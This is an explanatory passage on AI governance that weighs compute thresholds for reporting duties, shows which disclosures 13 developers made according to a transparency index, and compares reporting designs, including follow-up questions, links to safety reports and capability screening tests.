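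Her critique is mostly about the threshold that triggers reporting. If both duties began at 10²⁵ operations, the developer of a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ would file neither a compute notice nor a 200-page safety report. Requiring a longer report wouldn't fix that, though it would help officials tell apart the models above the threshold.

### The defence of a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which seems to have been published soon after California's governor questioned thresholds in September 2024, develops the same defence. It concentrates on dangers that no model poses yet but the next generation might. It argues that those dangers should appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so regulators should test those models and raise the threshold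 if they find no such dangers. Whether a company can release a model should depend on the test results.

Transformer's best argument for a compute threshold is that, without one, finding dangerous models would mean running expensive tests on every new model, which large companies could afford but start-ups couldn't. Other triggers, such as the number of users, are often known only after release.

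The article's own example shows why a compute threshold is hard to choose. It suggested a threshold between GPT-4's compute and what people expected GPT-5 to use. But GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so a regulator who set the threshold too high could have missed it. The article anticipated this problem and suggested counting reinforcement learning or inference compute, or including models with similar capabilities, though it called the last option "a bit of a fudge".

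The argument has changed little since then. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still cited Hooker on the erosion of thresholds, while *Beyond Training*, from the same year, accepted compute as a pre-screen. Transformer, like Heim and Koessler, defends a threshold that leads to tests. None of them claims that a regulator would learn enough from the compute figure alone.

### What developers already publish

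A short notice might still give officials more new information than its length suggests, because developers publish many test results but usually keep their training compute secret. Readers can check this against the index that Wan and colleagues released in December 2025, which covers each company's flagship model as of May that year.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
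| Capability evaluations | 12 |
| Measures against theft of model weights | 8 |
| Pre-release risk evaluations, published at release | 4 |
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the capability evaluations | 2 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the risk evaluations | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed their training compute, and their models are small. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, IBM's $2 million would buy about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and Writer's $6 million about 9 × 10²⁴. Prices have changed since then, but both models were probably well below 10²⁶ operations. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that outsiders think used the most compute. OpenAI and Anthropic both published risk evaluations, but neither scored a point on the index's nine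 compute questions.

Some companies have become less open about compute. AI21 Labs disclosed a figure of 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 but none for its 2025 model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer to hide compute because they see it as a competitive advantage. High capability scores help sell a model, but bad risk results could be used in a lawsuit.

So the claim holds for capability scores but not for risk results. If a government asked OpenAI for benchmark results, it would mostly collect numbers that are already on the company's website, while a compute notice would give it a figure that OpenAI doesn't publish. But nine of the 13 companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, didn't meet the index's standard for publishing risk results. California's SB 53 has probably narrowed that gap since January 2026 by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

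An exact compute figure for a finished model may not change what officials do, because outside researchers can often estimate the model's compute. The planned date of the next training run is probably more useful to officials, since outsiders have little way of estimating it.

### Between a notice and a full report

Regulators could also start with a compute notice and ask for more only in some cases.

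**Follow-up questions.** Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, every notice led to a questionnaire. Officials could instead send questions only when a notice contains something unusual, such as a company's first large run or a plan to use ten times as much compute as before. This would save work on both sides and let a small agency use its few experts where it most needs them. But if officials can ask about anything, developers can't prepare, and a compulsory question about known dangers gives developers a reason not to look for any, because they would have to report what they found. Publishing a fixed list of questions in advance would let developers prepare, but it wouldn't remove their reason to avoid looking for dangers.

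Regulators could also ask for a link to the published safety report. The developer would file its compute notice before training and add the link when it released the model. Officials wouldn't have to store secret test results, and the developer would have almost nothing extra to write. This would suit California, which can't easily spot a missing report because it collects no compute notices. If a released model's notice had no link, officials would see at once that the report was missing.

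However, a published report leaves out the most sensitive results and comes too late for officials to act before release. A company might never publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Companies can also edit a report after publishing it, as OpenAI did twice with its GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026, so officials would need to keep dated copies.

Regulators could require full results only from developers whose models score above a set capability level on a short screening test, which every developer above the compute threshold would run. Suppose 80 models cross the compute threshold and eight of them are dangerous. If the test flags six of those eight and seven harmless models, officials read 13 full reports instead of 80. At 600 hours per report, they spend 7,800 hours instead of 48,000, but they miss two dangerous models.

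The number of attempts and the amount of computation a model gets during testing matter more if developers can influence the screening. A company whose model is close to the threshold could reduce either one to keep the result just below it. Government testers would have less reason to do that, but they would need early access to the model and a test for each kind of danger, not just the hacking covered by Executive Order 14409.

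Companies could also set the level themselves, as OpenAI does with its "Critical" category. They know their models best, but two companies might set different levels, and officials would then receive full results from the stricter company and nothing from the other.
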